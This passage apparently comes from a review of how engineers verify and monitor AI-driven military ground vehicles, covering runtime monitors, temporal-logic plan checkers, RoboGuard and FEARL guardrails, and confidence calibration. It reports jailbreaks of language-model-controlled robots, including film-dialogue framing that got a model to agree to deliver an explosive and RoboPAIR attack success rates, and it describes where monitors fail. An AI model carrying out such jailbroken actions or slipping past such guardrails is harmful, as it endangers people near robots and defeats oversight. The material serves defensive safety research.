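The monitor needs a different kind of sensor so that it doesn't share the controller's errors. A laser scanner, for example, measures the distance to anything that sticks up from the track, whether or not a network recognises it as a person. The monitor can also check its inputs for missing signals and impossible values. When such a check fails, Auto GCAS stays inactive and the pilot keeps flying. A driverless vehicle has nobody to take over, so it should probably slow down or stop.

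The Department of Defense describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy, but adds that the anomaly detector may use machine learning. A learned detector may catch problems nobody wrote a rule for. However, if the safety guarantee depends on it, engineers still have to verify a learned component.

A laser scanner will also stop the vehicle for tall grass. Suppose the vehicle makes one false stop per kilometre, and a remote operator needs two minutes to clear each. A 20-kilometre run at 10 metres per second then takes 33 minutes of driving and 40 minutes of standing still. An enemy who knows the rule can cause more stops by placing a few dummies along the route. Driving at 5 metres per second reduces the trigger distance from 15 metres to 6.5, so fewer objects set off the brakes, but it doubles the driving time. Developers can also keep the monitor on while they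 train the network, which may teach the network to avoid situations that trigger the fallback.

Stopping may be the most dangerous thing the vehicle can do under fire. Engineers can provide several fallbacks, such as braking, reversing and driving to the last covered position. Hobbs and colleagues describe a mid-air collision system that considers nine manoeuvres, and a common approach is to wait until only one is left and then use it. But driving to cover requires much more perception than braking, so it is harder to verify.

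When a monitor enforces several limits, the fallbacks can also conflict. One modular design deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft may cross a geofence to avoid the ground. An integrated design can search for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to build. In either case, someone has to decide in advance which limit matters more. For a supply vehicle under fire, that could mean weighing the loss of the cargo against hitting a person on the track.

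Legal and tactical judgements are harder still, because they have no equivalent of h. No measurement like height above the ground separates a soldier who is fighting from one who is surrendering. Engineers can enforce limits that a monitor can measure, such as preventing a weapon from firing outside an agreed area, after a set time or without an operator's authorisation. These limits would prevent some unlawful attacks, but an attack on a surrendering soldier could satisfy all of them. Guardrails on plans written by language models have the same difficulty.

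A monitor can prevent only the harms for which someone has managed to write a constraint. The Department of Defense's claim that runtime assurance "ensures the ethical deployment of autonomous systems" by enforcing predefined constraints is therefore too strong for a weapon. The department also acknowledges that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

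## What can be verified when the model is pre-trained and multimodal?

DARPA's *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)* is a call for research on robots that take orders in ordinary language and rely on large pre-trained models. DARPA wants to know how far engineers can assure that such robots "will behave only as directed and intended". An assurance may be probabilistic, provided its assumptions are clear. DARPA also accepts negative results, such as a proof that some short instruction will always make a certain kind of robot misbehave. Each award is $100,000 to $300,000 for about one person-year of work. The call closed in January 2025, and DARPA lists the research as still under way.

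### Why earlier methods don't carry over

DARPA says existing methods are inadequate because formal verifiers don't scale to these models, training the models to behave well isn't robust, and no method covers the complex situations a robot may meet in an unconstrained environment.

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have about 13,000 parameters each. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model described in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has 7 billion, about half a million times as many. The 2026 competition showed that even tiny transformers are hard to verify. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks with simple activations such as ReLUs.

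Open-ended instructions cause a different problem because engineers can't list all the meaningful ones. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ strings of ten words, though most are gibberish. Engineers also can't define a set of "close" instructions the way they do for images, because adding one word can reverse what the robot should do, as with "enter the village" and "never enter the village."

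Engineers also know little about the data another company used to train a model, and may not know whether it included their own test images. If it did, a high score on those images may partly reflect memorisation.

A person detector has only a few possible answers, so testers can count each kind of error. A language model can invent content, for example by planning a route over a bridge that doesn't exist. Users can also jailbreak it, which means tricking it into ignoring its safety training. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes how a model agreed to deliver an explosive device after researchers presented their instructions as film dialogue.

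Finally, vendors update their models. At ten journeys a day, it takes 30 days to run the 299 failure-free journeys that support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. If the vendor replaces the model every month, the evidence is out of date almost as soon as it is complete. An armed force can keep a fixed copy, but it then doesn't receive the vendor's corrections.

### Checking the plan instead of the model

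If the model writes a plan before the robot moves, engineers can check the plan and ignore the model's weights. They write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Take the instruction "never enter zone A; always report before moving on". One translation is

G ¬a
G (move → X (¬move U report))

G means always, X means from the next step, and U means until. The first line forbids the vehicle from being in zone A. The second means that once the vehicle has moved, it may not move again until it has reported.

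A program called a model checker turns the second rule into a small machine with three states: "clear to move", "report due" and "rule broken". The machine starts at "clear to move". A move changes the state to "report due", and a report changes it back. A move while a report is due changes the state permanently to "rule broken". The checker accepts a plan that ends at "clear to move" and never enters zone A.

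Suppose a language model proposes this plan for taking ammunition to the second bridge:

| Step | Action | In zone A? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the crossroads | No | Report due |
| 2 | Report | No | Clear to move |
| 3 | Go to the mill | No | Report due |
| 4 | Go to the second bridge | No | Rule broken |
| 5 | Report | No | Rule broken |

The checker rejects the plan because the vehicle leaves the mill without reporting. If the model adds a report after step 3, the checker accepts the plan. The check takes one pass through the plan and stays valid when the vendor updates the model.

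However, engineers now have to trust the translation into logic. "Always report before moving on" could also mean that the vehicle must report before every move, including the first. Under that reading, the corrected plan is still wrong because the vehicle leaves the depot without reporting. A checker can't determine which reading the officer intended.

The checker can also miss violations when a plan names only destinations, as in "Go to the second bridge." If the road from the mill to the bridge runs through zone A, the checker will accept a plan that breaks the first rule. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the plan to list every stretch of road, provided the map is correct.

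*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) applied temporal-logic constraints to robots driven by language models, drawing on earlier work on runtime monitoring. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* that such methods typically require someone to write the constraints by hand. That is impractical if nobody knows in advance which rooms, people and objects the robot will find.

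### RoboGuard

Ravichandran and colleagues therefore have a language model write the constraints. Their system, RoboGuard, which SAFRON helped to fund, starts with a few general rules, which in the experiments were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically, and to avoid potentially hazardous areas. As the robot explores, it builds a map of regions and objects. A language model reads the rules and the map, reasons through each rule, and writes temporal-logic constraints for that place. For example, if the map shows a person in a region, the constraint might forbid the robot from driving there. This model never receives the user's instructions, so a user can't jailbreak it directly.

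A conventional program then checks whether the plan satisfies the constraints, much as in the worked example. If it does, the robot carries it out. If not, the program replaces it with one that does. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the constraints, whatever the original plan was. They add that safety depends on whether the constraints match what the designer means by safe.

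The tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, running into a person or finding the worst place to detonate a bomb. Ten wordings of each, tried in three simulated environments, gave 210 trials per attack. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
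| RoboPAIR, a program that generates jailbreaks | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

RoboGuard didn't block any of the safe tasks. In trials with 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it.

These are large reductions, but 5.2% is still high when an enemy can keep trying. If 20 independent attacks each had that chance of success, at least one would succeed about 66% of the time. The 35 real-world requests were also rewordings of only seven behaviours, so they provide less evidence than 35 unrelated requests would.

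The checking program enforces whatever constraints it receives, so the failures came from the language model that wrote the constraints. In some cases the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of environments, removing the model's written reasoning step raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%. Removing that step and also making the model's output more random raised the rate to 25.7%.

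RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one real-world trial, the robot was instructed to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard wrote a constraint forbidding the collision only after the robot detected someone. If the supply vehicle's mapping software fails to detect a soldier lying flat, RoboGuard has no basis for writing a constraint that protects him.

Even when a vision-language-action model writes a correct plan, its movements may not follow it. It may write "pick up the box" and then reach for the can. *Do What You Say* (2025) addresses this by generating ten possible sequences of movements for each step, running each in a simulator, and using a vision-language model to check whether the result matches the step. Engineers then have to trust the simulator and the second model.

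### Rules about wheels and ears

A network that only classifies images produces no plan to check. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, write specifications for such networks in terms of concepts instead of pixels. One rule is that if the classifier outputs "truck", the image must show "wheels" more strongly than "ears".

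To measure the strength of a concept, Mangal and colleagues use CLIP, a vision-language model that converts images and text into lists of numbers and was trained to give an image and its caption similar lists. They represent the concept "metallic" by averaging CLIP's lists for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". They also fit a linear formula that converts the classifier's features into CLIP's numbers, so they can compare what the classifier has extracted from an image with any concept.

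To see how the proof works, suppose a classifier reduces each image to two features, w₁ and w₂, between 0 and 1, and answers "truck" if w₁ is greater than w₂. The rule to check is that "wheels" is stronger than "ears" whenever the classifier answers "truck". After conversion, the strength of "wheels" is w₁ and the strength of "ears" is 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂, so "wheels" is stronger only when w₁ is more than twice w₂. With w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.6, the classifier answers "truck", but "ears" scores 1.02 and "wheels" only 0.9, so the rule fails. If engineers consider only cases in which w₁ is at least 0.8 and w₂ at most 0.3, the rule always holds, because w₁ is always more than twice w₂.

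The proof is easy because every condition here is linear. The conditions are also linear in the real case, because Mangal and colleagues used a classifier whose last layer is linear. Each rule took at most a few seconds to check. But the proof starts from the features and doesn't cover how the network computes them from pixels.

Mangal and colleagues tried this on a network that sorts photographs into ten classes with 97% accuracy. For each class, they drew boxes around the feature values of real images and checked the rules inside each box. The rules held only in small regions. For trucks and cars, three boxes satisfied every rule, but each contained a single point. They blame many violations on noise, since a box around real feature values also contains combinations that no meaningful image produces. Removing the noise would require an exact description of realistic images, which nobody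 has.

This method requires trusting the concept labels and the conversion between the two models. The conversion explained about 79% of the variation in CLIP's features on test images. CLIP classified one photograph of a plane correctly, but the converted features were classified as a ship.

Concepts can also be ambiguous. In *Semantic Verification of Foundation Models*, Jha gives an example in which one model describes a person in military gear as ready to take a photographic shot. A second model assigns only 30% confidence to the person holding a gun, and a third classifies the person as a threat. Jha attributes the threat label to the two meanings of "shot" and the loss of the second model's uncertainty. Jha's group wants to verify that the models' concepts agree with one another and with people's. It also compares how often the rules hold on ordinary and deliberately altered images.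 On altered images of trucks, some rules, such as "wheels" over "tail", became unreliable, so such rules might be useful as a warning during operation.

For the supply vehicle, engineers could require that whenever the detector reports no person, the concept "bare gravel" is stronger than "soldier lying down". They could write this rule without any labelled images of prone soldiers. But the rule would not protect a soldier if the detector's features were the same for him and a sun-warmed rock, as they are in the toy detector, because any formula that converts those features into concepts would give both the same result.

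### A small network with the last word

Another approach leaves the large model unverified and has a small network choose the final action. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) describe one such system, FEARL, in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*. The large model reads the camera images and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives direct measurements, such as laser distances or the robot's position. Engineers verify that the small network follows its safety rules for every list of numbers the large model could send.

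Suppose the small network computes y = d − 3 + z, where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres and z is the large model's message, which is at most 1. The vehicle drives forward if y is above zero. The rule is that it must never drive forward with an obstacle 1.5 metres away or less. At those distances, y is at most 1.5 − 3 + 1 = −0.5, so the vehicle never drives forward, whatever the large model's inputs or errors. This guarantee depends on the limit on z, because a message of 10 would make y positive at any distance.

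A real network usually breaks its rules for some inputs. Corsi and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into a region where a verification tool certifies the network and a remainder where a shield checks each action. The certificate is probabilistic and allows a small share of the certified region to be unsafe. If that share is 0.1%, the certified region covers 90% of the inputs, and the robot encounters all inputs equally often, violations occur at most 0.09% of the time. If the robot encounters some inputs 50 times as often as it would under that even distribution, the bound rises to 4.5%.

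Corsi and colleagues report that the shield allowed no safety violations in three simulated domains, while intervening rarely and reducing performance only slightly. One version used an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model. They also ran the indoor navigation system on a real robot without retraining.

This is probably the most promising of the designs here for collision avoidance, since the proof still holds when the pre-trained model hallucinates or its vendor updates it. It works only for rules that engineers can express using a few reliable measurements. If the supply vehicle's laser scans in one horizontal plane at knee height, the beam passes over a soldier lying flat. The small network then receives a false measurement, so the proof of its safe behaviour does not protect the soldier.

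### Proofs about a copy or a part

Engineers can also train a small network to imitate a large one, which is called distillation, and then verify the copy. The proof applies to the original only if they can also bound the difference between the two networks' outputs. Suppose they prove that the copy's steering command never exceeds 8 degrees, and that the original's command never differs from the copy's by more than 1 degree. The original's command then never exceeds 9 degrees.

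The second proof is harder because it still requires analyzing the large network. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) tests a method for it on a network with 4.2 million parameters and a copy with 67,000. The larger network has less than a thousandth as many parameters as OpenVLA, and it predicts how a system moves instead of interpreting images and instructions. If engineers compare the original and the copy only on test images, they get statistical evidence that the two match, but no proof about the original.

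*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) analyses circuits, the parts of a transformer that carry out a particular task. Where possible, the method translates the circuit into a form that a logic solver can handle. If the circuit is too complicated, the method replaces it with a simpler substitute after checking that both give the same answers on a limited set of inputs. The resulting proof covers the substitute or the recorded answers, not the circuit's original calculation. The rest of the model may also produce the same output by another route, so a proof about one part does not necessarily limit what the whole model does.

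### Guardrails or safety training

RoboGuard and FEARL both place a separate safeguard between the large model and the motors. Kim and colleagues argue that such modular guardrails are necessary because safety training improves a model's typical behaviour but can't stop a bad action if the model responds wrongly to a new hazard. They propose one gate for movements, which can prevent a collision but can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and another for plans, which may detect this but is too slow to prevent a collision.

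Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, build safety into the model through training and then run it without a shield. They criticise earlier methods that maximise

reward − λ × safety cost

Suppose a dangerous shortcut earns 10 points of reward and has an expected safety cost of 3, weighted by λ = 2. The model still gains 10 − (2 × 3) = 4 points by taking it. Raising λ to 4 removes the gain but can also make the model too cautious where there is little danger.

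ShieldVLA instead trains a second network, a critic, to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. Training rewards only task progress when the critic estimates that it can, and only safety otherwise. A vision-language model supplies the safety scores by answering questions about each camera image, such as how close the nearest obstacle is. Across five benchmarks, Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA's average safety cost was 57% lower than that of SafeVLA, which uses a penalty, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

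This shows that safety training need not make a robot worse at its job. Safety training also acts on small errors early, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that these can build up over a long task until the result is unsafe. But a 57% reduction leaves 43% of the cost. Tayal and Nambi present their safety results as empirical, because the critic learns from limited data and from another model's judgements.

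Guardrails also have drawbacks. Corsi and colleagues point out that a shield takes time to compute and may substitute an action that is safe but poor for the task. Kim and colleagues warn that several cautious modules together can make a robot freeze. In their example, a household robot carrying a hot pan sees a child approach. Stopping would leave it holding the pan next to the child, so they suggest increasing the required distance from 0.3 to 1 metre and taking another route.

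They also acknowledge that a guardrail built on a pre-trained model may share the errors of the model it checks. In RoboGuard's experiments, the planner and the guardrail both used GPT-4o. Hiding the user's instructions from the guardrail protects it against jailbreaks, but if GPT-4o doesn't recognise an object as dangerous, the planner and the guardrail may both miss the danger.

The two approaches are compatible, and the researchers in Penn Engineering's account recommend safety training as well as explicit rules and checks at several stages. For a military vehicle, the formal safety claim should probably rest on the guardrail, because engineers can test it separately and keep it fixed when the model changes. Training can then reduce how often the guardrail has to intervene. Suppose the model proposes 100 unsafe actions a month and the guardrail stops 98. Training that halves the number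 of unsafe proposals might also halve the number that get through, from two to one. But if the training and the guardrail rely on similar models to recognise danger, the same two might still get through.

### A commander for simulated battles

Pre-trained models have given orders in simulated combat. Wang, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Tactical Decision for Multi–UGV Confrontation with a Vision–Language Model–Based Commander*, built a commander for five uncrewed ground vehicles fighting five others. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model describes the battlefield from an overhead image. A 3-billion-parameter language model then gives each vehicle a task, such as attack, retreat or lure, and a point to drive to. Both models learned from a rule-based expert system.

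The commander won 83% of battles against a rule-based opponent and 80% against one trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). A single vision-language model that did both jobs won 67% and 71%. Wang and colleagues averaged ten experiments for each pairing, and each experiment probably contained several battles, since ten single battles can't produce a win rate of 83%. If each pairing had 30 battles, 25 wins would give a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 94%, which is too wide to show a clear advantage over 67%.

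The win rates also don't show the commander's poor perception. Its hallucination rates were 0.24 and 0.21 against the two opponents. Wang and colleagues say that most of these errors concerned the vehicles' positions and that the language model could often work around them. Each decision took about 15 seconds, long enough for a vehicle at its top speed of 2 metres per second to travel 30 metres, the full length of the arena. Unless the simulation paused during each decision, the commander's orders could be badly out of date by the time they arrived.

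The test left out most of what makes command difficult. The camera saw the whole arena from above, so the commander never faced unseen enemies. There were no civilians, surrendering soldiers, decoys or jamming, and the opponents followed fixed strategies. Wang and colleagues tested larger teams of seven and nine vehicles, but not a different kind of battlefield or a real vehicle.

Winning also doesn't show that the orders were acceptable. The evaluation counted wins and survivors, so it did not penalise an order to attack the wrong vehicle if the team still won. A temporal-logic check could reject orders that break a stated rule, but if it relied on the commander's own description of the battlefield, it would carry over any error in a vehicle's position. The simulator stores every vehicle's true position, so testers could check each order against those positions and count the orders the commander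 should not have given.

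## How can uncertainty be measured in pre-trained multimodal models?

Testers can count a model's bad orders after a simulated battle, but an operator in the field needs a warning before the vehicle carries one out. A person detector gives a rough warning because it assigns a probability to each of its few possible answers. A single such probability is not enough for a pre-trained model that writes plans or moves a robot.

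The probability a model gives an answer can misrepresent its uncertainty, partly because the same meaning can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to "stop at the bridge", 0.3 to "halt by the bridge", 0.2 to "wait at the bridge" and 0.1 to "cross the bridge". Its most likely answer has a probability of only 0.4, but the probability that it will tell the vehicle to stop is 0.9. The length of an answer also affects its probability. Models produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. At 0.95 per token, an answer of 5 tokens has a probability of 0.77 and one of 20 tokens has 0.36, even if both are equally likely to be right.

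The source of an error also matters, because misreading the image, misunderstanding the instruction and choosing the wrong movement each call for a different remedy. *VL-Calibration* (2026) therefore trains vision-language models to give separate confidences for what they see and for their reasoning. It argues that habits learned from text often dominate the reasoning and hide uncertainty about the image. It combines the two values with a harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which stays close to the lower one. With 0.2 for the image and 0.9 for the reasoning, the harmonic mean is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average is 0.55. An operator who sees the 0.2 knows to get the vehicle a better view rather than reword the order.

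Mistakes also build up over a task. If each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, a 50-step task succeeds only 61% of the time.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Engineers can read a model's token probabilities or prompt the model for a confidence estimate in words. Prompting is sometimes the only option, because some vendors don't give customers the probabilities.

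*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated confidence with average token probability on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible labels, in a clean version and 18 degraded ones. Qwen2-VL, a model with 2 billion parameters, stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its average token probability was much better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Under the strongest motion blur, token probability scored 0.96 and stated confidence 0.57, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing.

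This evidence is thin because the model got only seven of the 100 blurred photographs and one of the clean ones wrong, so the scores on clean photographs depend entirely on where that one error ranked. The evidence of failure in very low light is stronger because the model made many more errors there. Accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, while average stated confidence fell by 0.03 and average token probability by 0.06. A second model, SmolVLM, also failed in low light and rarely produced a usable confidence value. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model. A simple light sensor on the supply vehicle could do part of this check.

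Stated confidence may also depend little on the reasoning before it. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe an image, reason in writing, answer, and then give a confidence from 0 to 10. They swapped the image description for a different one and kept the rest. Confidence hardly changed in about 40% of cases for an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters, and in 82% to 90% for a version trained with VL-Calibration. Hiding three quarters of the written steps lowered confidence slightly, but hiding all of them raised it again.

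The models often wrote "wait" or "let me recheck" while reasoning, but their confidence did not systematically drop afterwards. In the ordinary model, confidence changed by no more than 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale after 78.5% of these phrases.

Expected calibration error (ECE) does not reveal this problem. A larger model with the same calibration training had an ECE of only 0.081, yet its confidence was higher on average when its own reasoning was hidden from it. Yang and colleagues explain that a model can achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on easy and hard questions, without checking each individual case. These experiments mostly used mathematical problems, and the models still had the image and the question, so their confidence may have had some basis. But an officer who reads a careful argument followed by "9 out of 10" should not treat the number as an assessment of the argument.

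### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy gets round the problem of wording by comparing meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it for language models in 2023. Engineers put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in how it picks words, and group the answers that mean the same thing. They then calculate

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose the supply vehicle's model answers "What is on the track?" five times. Three answers describe a person lying down in different words, one describes a log, and one says the track is empty. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

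H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. For five answers, the entropy ranges from 0 when all share one meaning to ln 5, or 1.61, when all differ in meaning. Without grouping by meaning, the three descriptions of the person would count as separate answers, and the result would also be 1.61.

A second language model can group the answers by judging whether two answers imply each other, but its judgement may be wrong. If it treats "pass the village" and "pass north of the village" as the same plan, it hides a difference that could matter a great deal. Five samples can also miss a rare answer. If the model gives a dangerous answer 20% of the time, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five samples will be harmless.

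### A robot that asks for help

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, which applies this method to a robot's plans. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and KnowNo adds E for "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, so each option's probability is that of a single token, however the plan is worded. A calibration set provides a probability threshold. If only one option is above it, the robot carries out that option. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

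Suppose someone tells the supply vehicle to take ammunition "to the bridge" and there are two bridges. The model assigns a probability of 0.48 to the first bridge, 0.40 to the second and 0.12 to everything else. Both bridges exceed the threshold of 0.2, so the vehicle asks which one to go to. If the model assigned 0.9 to the second bridge, the vehicle would drive there without asking.

Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks when tasks have several steps. They score each task by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so a task whose correct steps got 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 scores 0.3. This gives a guarantee for the complete task, which coverage of each separate step does not.

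The researchers tested KnowNo on two real robots. One arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target of 75% correct plans. A mobile robot worked in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The "simple set" method in the table adds options, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a limit. The researchers adjusted this limit so that the method's planning success matched KnowNo's.

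| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, several steps | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simple set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, one step | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets for planning, but it relied heavily on human help. The sorting arm asked for help in 92% of trials, although the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. In the kitchen, the task completion rate was 11 percentage points lower than the rate of correct plans because of failures outside the planner. The guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes the surroundings correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers correctly.

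### Confidence in movements

A vision-language-action model may produce movements directly from an image, without giving a person options to choose from. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, estimated the chance that such a model would complete its task by averaging the probabilities of the action tokens it selected. This average can be high even when one token has a low probability. If an arm has seven movement values and the model gives 0.98 to six of them and 0.30 to the seventh, the average is still 0.88.

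They tested four families of models in LIBERO, a simulator in which robot arms move household objects, with 500 trials for each set of ten tasks. In most of their comparisons over time, calibration was best about halfway through a task. At the start, the model had few observations. Near the end, it could have high confidence in its next movement even though the task had already failed. For example, it may still have high confidence in how to close the gripper after the arm has knocked over a bottle.

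This suggests letting a robot proceed carefully until just before it does something irreversible, then checking its confidence. Zollo and Zemel tested the idea on recorded runs, using a rule that stops the arm if confidence is unusually low and an object is close. The rule might have stopped the arm before it knocked over a wine bottle in one run, but it would have interrupted a successful grasp in another.

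The researchers also averaged each model's confidence over 20 reworded versions of each instruction, such as "pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug", while the robot followed the original. This reduced ECE by up to about 40% for OpenVLA, with smaller and less consistent improvements for the other models. Each estimate requires 20 extra runs of the model, although suitable hardware can do them in parallel.

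### A failure detector inside the model

Robots that use these models often fail at tasks they were not trained for. *SAFE* (2025) reports success rates of 80% to 90% on familiar tasks and 30% to 60% on new ones. It describes a detector that reads the features in the model's last layer, just before the model produces a movement. A small network converts these features into a failure score at each step. Training the detector requires only recorded runs labelled "succeeded" or "failed", not a record of when each failure began.

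In the simpler version, the scores add up over time. If the network outputs 0.1 at each of 20 steps, the total is 2, and five more steps at 0.8 raise it to 6. An alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold that changes during the run. Engineers set this threshold by conformal prediction, using successful runs.

The simulated tests covered ten LIBERO tasks and eight tasks on two other robots. For the real tests, a Franka arm performed 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. The researchers kept some tasks out of training to see whether the detector worked on new ones. Failed runs in LIBERO always lasted longer than successful ones, so run length alone would have identified every failure. The researchers removed this cue by judging all runs of a task at the same time step. The table shows how well each method ranked failed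 runs above successful ones.

| Model and setting | Best token measure, new tasks | Cluster entropy, new tasks | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| π₀, LIBERO | Not applicable | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| π₀, two other simulated robots | Not applicable | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| π₀-FAST, real arm | 0.54 | Not tested | 0.87 | 0.64 |

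Cluster entropy adapts semantic entropy to movements. The model generates ten actions, a program groups similar ones, and the entropy of the groups is the failure score. It matched SAFE in two of the simulated settings and did no better than guessing in another. Generating ten actions made the π₀ models 1.5 to 2.2 times slower, whereas SAFE added less than a millisecond.

The last row matters most for a military vehicle. On a real robot with new tasks, a failed run had a higher score than a successful one only 64% of the time. The researchers suspect that the robot failed in more varied ways on the real tasks, so the failures had less in common for the detector to learn. Training and testing used the same arm, so moving to a new vehicle in a new country would be a much larger change.

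In simulation, SAFE often raised the alarm before the point when people watching the failed runs said they would have stepped in. For π₀-FAST, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, perhaps because some starting positions were difficult. But in two examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper, and a vehicle about to hit someone would need an earlier warning.

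The conformal threshold is also meant to keep the false-alarm rate on successful runs at or below a chosen level. On new tasks, the rate exceeded that level in three of the five settings because the scores no longer resembled those in the calibration runs. SAFE also needs access to the model's internal features, which a vendor may not give an armed force.

### Do size and further training help?

There is no good evidence that larger multimodal models are reliably better calibrated. Ferdous tested only small models and did not establish how size affects calibration. Yang and colleagues included models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, a narrow range, and the disconnect between reasoning and confidence appeared at both sizes after calibration training.

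Better task performance does not reliably indicate better calibration. Zollo and Zemel found that two of their four model families, OpenVLA and MolmoAct, tended to have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on tasks where they succeeded more often. The other two, UniVLA and NORA, showed no clear trend. This may be because OpenVLA and MolmoAct learn to predict each movement value directly, while the others use compressed codes whose probabilities are less closely related to success.

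Further training can help in one respect and do harm in another. VL-Calibration's training lowers ECE but appears to make confidence depend even less on the reasoning. In the KnowNo kitchen task, a version of the PaLM 2 language model further trained to follow instructions needed an average of 1.86 options per set instead of 2.22, but asked for help just as often. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, KnowNo still reached its planning target, but only by asking for help 86% of the time.

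To separate these effects, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data, then apply the same further training to each and measure ECE, error ranking and sensitivity to the reasoning. They would also need to repeat the measurements on degraded images.

### Overhead images and air operations

Most of these results come from experiments involving kitchens, tabletops and food. The best evidence on overhead images is the experiment by Lehmann and colleagues described earlier, in which pre-trained image encoders remained confident as artificial cloud covered the scene. However, that experiment tested classifiers, not models that write answers or plans.

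Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) come closer to military use with a system for the Brazilian Air Force. It supports analysts' decisions and does not control any aircraft or weapon. The system runs offline because analysts cannot send classified images to a cloud service. It finds relevant passages in a manual on radars, antennas and other electronic targets, and a language model uses them to answer questions and cite the source. A separate vision-language model can process reconnaissance images.

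In a pilot study, the system answered eight of ten multiple-choice questions correctly in 7.1 minutes, without explaining its answers. Of four analysts who used only the manual, three answered all ten correctly and one answered eight, and they took 26.5 minutes on average. With ten questions, the 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%. An analyst would need explanations to check the system's answers, and it took 20.3 minutes when it had to provide them.

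The questions were about radio waves and antennas, so the study did not test how well the system interprets images. It also did not measure confidence or have the analysts work with the system. References to the manual help an analyst check an answer, but they don't show how likely it is to be wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite separate work on aerial monitoring in which multimodal models could make overconfident errors, and they call for future evaluations to include calibration. A useful next test would have the system identify several hundred radars in reconnaissance images, including types missing from the manual, and check whether its confidence is lower for those types.

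### Whole missions, new theatres and cut links

KnowNo's guarantee for a whole task comes closest to coverage of a mission, but Ren and colleagues demonstrated it on short tasks. Calibrating on longer missions would lower the threshold and make the vehicle ask for help more often. Each mission would also count as only one example, so collecting 400, as Ren and colleagues did, would take 40 days at ten missions a day. Engineers could test this approach by calibrating on missions of 5, 15 and 30 steps, running new missions of each length, and counting those in which the set left out the correct step at least once.

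None of these methods has a demonstrated guarantee on battlefield data. An armed force could set every threshold on its home training area and keep them unchanged during an exercise elsewhere, with smoke, camouflage, damaged vehicles and an opposing team. Testers would count each method's missed failures and false alarms separately for each condition. SAFE's ranking score fell from 0.87 to 0.64 when only the robot arm's tasks changed, so the drop in such an exercise could be large.

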